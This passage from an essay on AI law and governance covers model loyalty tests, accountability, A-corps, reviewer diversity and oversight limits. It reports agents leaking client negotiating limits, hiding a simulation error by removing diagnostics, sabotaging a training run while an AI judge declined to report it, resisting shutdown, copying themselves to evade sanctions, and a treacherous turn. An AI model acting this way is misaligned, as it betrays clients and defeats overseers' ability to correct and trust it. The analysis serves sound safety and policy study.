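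Liu tested only open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters and turned off or limited their step-by-step reasoning, so the 48% figure does not describe the leading commercial systems. The test used the models as their developers had released them, so the figure is better evidence that general training in helpfulness and honesty does not reliably produce a faithful agent. It does not measure how well training for loyalty works.

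Liu also tested remedies on Qwen3.5-9B, which ranked in the middle of the 17 models. Adding a checklist of fiduciary duties to its instructions made no significant difference. Instructions from another loyalty test reduced breaches, but the model then reached agreement in only 26% of negotiations, down from 59%. A separate program that blocked unauthorised commitments stopped nearly all of them, but it didn't prevent disclosures because it checked only what the model agreed to, not its messages. A filter on outgoing messages could catch a sentence stating the client's limit, but it would have more trouble with an agent that revealed the limit through the pattern of its offers.

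## Where the comparison with human professionals fails

Liu found that a checklist of fiduciary duties made no significant difference to how loyally a model negotiated. A human negotiator with the same checklist would also know that they could lose the client, or their job, if they leaked a client's negotiating limit. The law on professionals relies heavily on that kind of knowledge, and on other features of people that AI systems may lack.

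### Sanctions that never reach the model

An airline pilot who skips a safety check risks losing their licence and career, and possibly going to prison. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls the lack of similar risks for AI "accountability asymmetry". When an AI agent does harm, the company and its staff bear the consequences, while the model that chose the action has no future at stake.

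His example is an agent that has to fix a failed physics simulation. It could correct the physics, or make the run finish by loosening a tolerance or removing the diagnostic that shows something is wrong. A scientist who took the shortcut would worry about colleagues finding out. A model may predict just as well that the shortcut will hide an error, and still take it if the deployment rewards finished runs strongly enough. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that punishing an agent afterwards has not been shown to change what it does next.

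One reply is that autopilots don't face punishment either, because regulators hold their manufacturers responsible. DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right. The difference between people and AI is also smaller than the example of the pilot suggests. Few negligent injuries in New York hospitals led to malpractice claims, so a careless doctor had little to fear from any one mistake. In the market experiment by Pierucci and colleagues, fines reduced collusion even though the AI agents had no careers to lose.

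But those fines worked only because they obstructed the agents' goal. An airline can assume that a pilot would not want to lose their licence, whereas developers cannot yet be sure what goals their models have.

### Giving a model something to lose

Some legal scholars would remove the asymmetry by letting AI systems control property that a court could take away. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued in its own name.

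They compare current law to a system that could punish only Walmart when one of its employees went on a killing spree. Walmart often cannot foresee such a crime, but the employee knows the plan and can choose not to carry it out. The owner of an AI agent is in a similar position, because watching every decision would defeat the purpose of having an agent. An A-corp that had to pay damages would have less money and computing power to pursue its goals, whatever they were, so its agents would have a reason to be careful even if they did not care about the law.

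A court would first have to know which agent to punish. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever Betty misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. Copies of a model pose the same problem on a much larger scale. Under the proposal, a digital certificate would tie each legally valid action to one A-corp. The agents in charge of the A-corp would have a reason to share its certificate only with agents that had the same goals. Courts could then punish the A-corp without identifying which copy inside it was responsible.

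DeBardeleben opposes giving models a stake, at least for now. Most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future, and a model often starts each request afresh unless its developer adds memory. More importantly, a system that wanted to survive or keep its authority might resist shutdown or conceal its faults, and threatening to punish it would then make it harder to control.

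An agent might also escape sanctions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that it could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company may avoid its debts by starting another. Arbel and colleagues would make registration compulsory for agents that deal with the public, and would require businesses to check an agent's credentials before dealing with it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that developers may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them money, that agents more capable than people may be impossible to disable, and that it is unclear whether the threat would deter them.

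A-corps seem most useful for ordinary commercial disputes, where the sums are modest and the agent needs to keep trading. For larger harms they would bring back the judgment-proof problem, since an A-corp with $100,000 has no more than that to lose.

### Separating the agent from its reviewers

DeBardeleben's remedy, which he calls engineered heterogeneity, is to ensure that the process proposing an action is not the only one that approves and audits it. In the physics example, one process would draft a change to the simulation, and a second would examine the change together with the diagnostic evidence. A gate would hold sensitive changes for further approval. The process that carried out the change could work only in a restricted area, and an auditor would later review the whole record for signs that the agent's authority was gradually expanding.

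The benefit of adding a second reviewer depends on how different it is from the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% get past both. But if the second reviewer misses 60% of what the first one missed, 6% get past both.

DeBardeleben cites an Anthropic simulation in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. The AI judge reviewing the record shared the agent's objection and declined to report the sabotage. He therefore recommends giving reviewers different tasks and information, using models from different developers, and sometimes rotating their roles. Models with similar training may still share blind spots, and a capable agent may learn to manipulate its reviewers. Human auditors can also fail together, as Enron's did, but they don't usually start with almost identical minds.

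### When the governed cannot follow the governor

Patients cannot read a scan as well as a surgeon, but another surgeon can. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of good government depend on this kind of rough mental parity between those who govern and those they govern. Theorists have rarely stated the assumption because it has always held.

Rost tests it on an imaginary AI authority that is far more capable than any human institution and has power over one defined area, such as treaty monitoring. People could override the system and would have to renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that it tries to do its job. He applies each of six tests to an existing institution first, then to the AI system.

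| Test | Question | Existing institution | Result for the imaginary authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | A secret risk score that Wisconsin judges may consult but not treat as decisive | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can others demand explanations and impose sanctions? | Central banks, which answer to legislatures | Fails for now; better technology might help |
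| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, who had a six-month limit | Fails for now; better technology might help |
| Non-domination | Can people prevent it from interfering with them arbitrarily? | The European Commission, which courts and member states check | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | EU bills, to which national parliaments can object | Fails; better institutions might help |
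| Resilience | Can the rest of the system cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better institutions might help |

Legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience would fail however engineers built the system, because the gap in ability itself causes the failure. Rost thinks institutional design might repair subsidiarity and resilience. For subsidiarity, independent reviewers could enforce limits on the authority's mandate, although legislatures would be tempted to keep expanding the mandate if the system did everything better than they did. For resilience, several systems that checked one another could replace a single system whose failure would be catastrophic.

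The other two are harder. If the system's reasoning is hidden, better tools may reveal it. But if people could not follow the reasoning even with full access, they could not judge whether it justified the decision. Non-domination fails even if the system never misuses its power, because people could not in practice stop it if it did.

When one safeguard fails, another can usually make up for it. If a central bank explains itself poorly, legislators can still see that inflation is too high and replace its leaders. Rost argues that a very large gap in ability between AI and humans would weaken legitimacy, accountability and non-domination together, because all three require somebody who can judge what the system is doing.

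An obvious objection is that these tests come from democratic theory, so an authority that nobody understands was bound to fail them. Rost answers that the tests give varied results for existing institutions, and that they separate failures that engineers or lawmakers might fix from those that need new theory. That distinction is useful but does not show that the tests are right. Someone who judged governments only by their outcomes would reject some of the tests, though Rost replies that citizens would still need an independent way to measure those outcomes.

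Rost's argument concerns AI in a governing role and is weaker when applied to laws that bind AI companies. Their executives are no harder to understand than other people. A regulator can check whether a company ran a required test or exceeded a spending cap without following the model's reasoning. The companies' customers are also still citizens who can change the law.

But regulators need to know what the model can do before they can decide which tests to require and where to set the caps. Rost says safeguards may start to fail together wherever abilities grow faster than the tools for understanding them. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach already relied on AI agents to read much of the record. It can also become hard to tell advising from governing. Wisconsin's judges could treat the risk score as advice because they could form their own view of a defendant. If executives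 could no longer judge their AI system's advice for themselves, the system would in effect be running the company, and Rost's argument would apply to it much more directly.

### One adviser and 10,000 accounts

Even a model that people could understand might act too often for them to supervise. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an article by the law firm ZwillGen, describes a "supervision paradox" in which a hypothetical human adviser nominally supervises 10,000 accounts that AI manages. An adviser who spent 40 hours a week only on this would have about 14 seconds a week for each account. Clients would still have a human fiduciary on paper, but no person would be exercising judgment on their behalf.

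Hiring more advisers would help, but spending five minutes a week on each account would take 21 full-time advisers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that such oversight can destroy much of an agent's value, which comes from working without constant supervision.

People may also get worse at overseeing AI as they do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine needs help. They cite evidence that experienced programmers who oversee coding agents start to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also describe a possible feedback loop, in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed plans and developers use those approvals to train the next model.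 *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails.

The usual reply is to use human attention more selectively. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at set points, depending on how risky and reversible the action is, and more freedom for agents that have proved reliable. But a good record on routine trades may be a poor guide to how an agent will handle a market crash. The timing of the request also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person is being notified and has no control over the action.

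Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to keep reviewers alert. An adviser could record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, review related trades as a batch, and regularly manage some accounts without AI. The firm could plant errors in the agent's work, move reviewers between tasks, and choose reviewers who gain nothing from approving a trade. But monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them think harder. Mitchell and colleagues draw the measures from earlier research on people and machines, and have not tested the whole set on AI agents.

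Scale also makes supervision easier in one way, because an auditor can look for bias across many recommendations. ZwillGen argues that loyalty is difficult to audit from results, and that is true of a single recommendation. But suppose two funds are equally suitable for all 10,000 clients and one pays the firm more. If the system chooses that one for 9,000 of them, the auditor has strong evidence of a bias that no single client could have found. Economists detected brokers' conflicts of interest in annuity sales in much the same way.

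A random audit of 200 out of 10,000 accounts would have a 98% chance of missing the one client who has just become seriously ill and needs different advice from everyone else. A good human adviser might have noticed the illness during a phone call.

ZwillGen suggests that, instead of imposing a fiduciary duty on the companies behind such systems, the law could treat a design that foreseeably produces disloyal advice as a product defect. The client would then have someone to sue, but ZwillGen worries that this approach would reduce loyalty to a compliance checklist, because product law is better at preventing injury than betrayal.

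### Rules for people who already know how to behave

The law can leave a great deal unsaid because it applies to people who have learned from parents, teachers and colleagues what is expected of them. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) gives the example of a worker who earns a dollar for each box carried across a room. When a vase appears in the usual path, the worker walks around it, even though the contract does not mention vases, expecting that breaking it could mean paying damages, losing the job or looking like an idiot. A robot with the same reward may knock the vase over if its training included no vases.

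Similarly, no statute lists everything that a surgeon's duty to take reasonable care requires, and courts hear about only a small fraction of operations. The duty works largely because medical schools and hospitals have spent years teaching surgeons what good care is. Legal tools for AI may therefore depend on AI already having the good dispositions that these tools are supposed to make less necessary.

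Fiduciary law offers a partial answer, because Lord King made his rule strict so that courts would not have to trust trustees. Hadfield also argues that a society's institutions, including informal ones such as an argument over who left the milk out, shape what people come to think is acceptable. On this view, good dispositions are partly a product of rules and sanctions. The people who run AI companies grew up among those institutions and can understand what a duty of reasonable care demands.

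But no such person is present when an agent encounters the vase. Hadfield thinks developers should not solve this by giving models a fixed list of values, because norms change quickly, as those about masks did during the pandemic. A written constitution also needs something like a court to decide what its general terms mean. She would instead train agents to work out what a community accepts, partly by watching what it punishes, and build services that agents could consult before acting. Juries of ordinary citizens could help decide which behaviour is acceptable.

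In the talk, Hadfield described these as research projects and reported no results showing that agents trained this way behave better. An agent can also know what a community punishes without caring about it. DeBardeleben's simulation agent could know that scientists disapprove of hidden errors and hide one anyway, and an agent that attended only to punishment might behave well only when watched. *Superintelligence and Law* argues that agents that accept the law from within have an advantage, because they would comply even without sanctions. Developers would have to train that disposition, so the argument from upbringing still largely holds for the model, though it is weak for the company.

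### Harm that allows no second attempt

The Grand Canyon collision helped bring about a new aviation agency, and Love Canal led to Superfund. These disasters were terrible for the people they hit, but investigators still had evidence and legislators still had time to change the rules. If people could no longer switch off an AI system, they might be unable to enforce any new rule. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that stop switches and rollbacks, which undo what a system has done, may not work when an agent's actions are irreversible.

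Most AI failures so far have been survivable. The Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own records. Governments can also demand evidence before anyone gets hurt, as the FDA's reviewer did with thalidomide. The argument therefore doesn't rule out learning from experience, provided small failures have the same causes as large ones.

An AI system with harmful goals might behave well while it was weak and act on those goals only once it was powerful enough to succeed, which researchers call a treacherous turn. Its good early record would then be no guide to how it would behave later. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would give such a system a legal way to acquire resources, where courts could see and seize them, and that other A-corps would have a reason to defend the legal order they profited from. Nobody has tested this, and it assumes that the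 other A-corps would be strong enough to defend that order and would not join the system in attacking it.

Institutions may learn less than they should even from a disaster they survive. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments added layers of regulation, but Rost cites research that found more continuity than change. The new Financial Stability Board could not enforce its standards, and banks' capital requirements stayed below what independent analysts thought necessary. The interests that had made the system fragile also influenced the reforms. Rost concludes that governments should build in resilience before a failure.

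Regulators would have little evidence about the worst risks. Ten years without an irreversible AI catastrophe would be about 90% likely if the annual risk were 1%, and about 99% likely if it were 0.1%, so a regulator could hardly tell the two risks apart after a decade without one. Near misses would be more informative, but only if they gave some warning of the larger danger and companies reported them.
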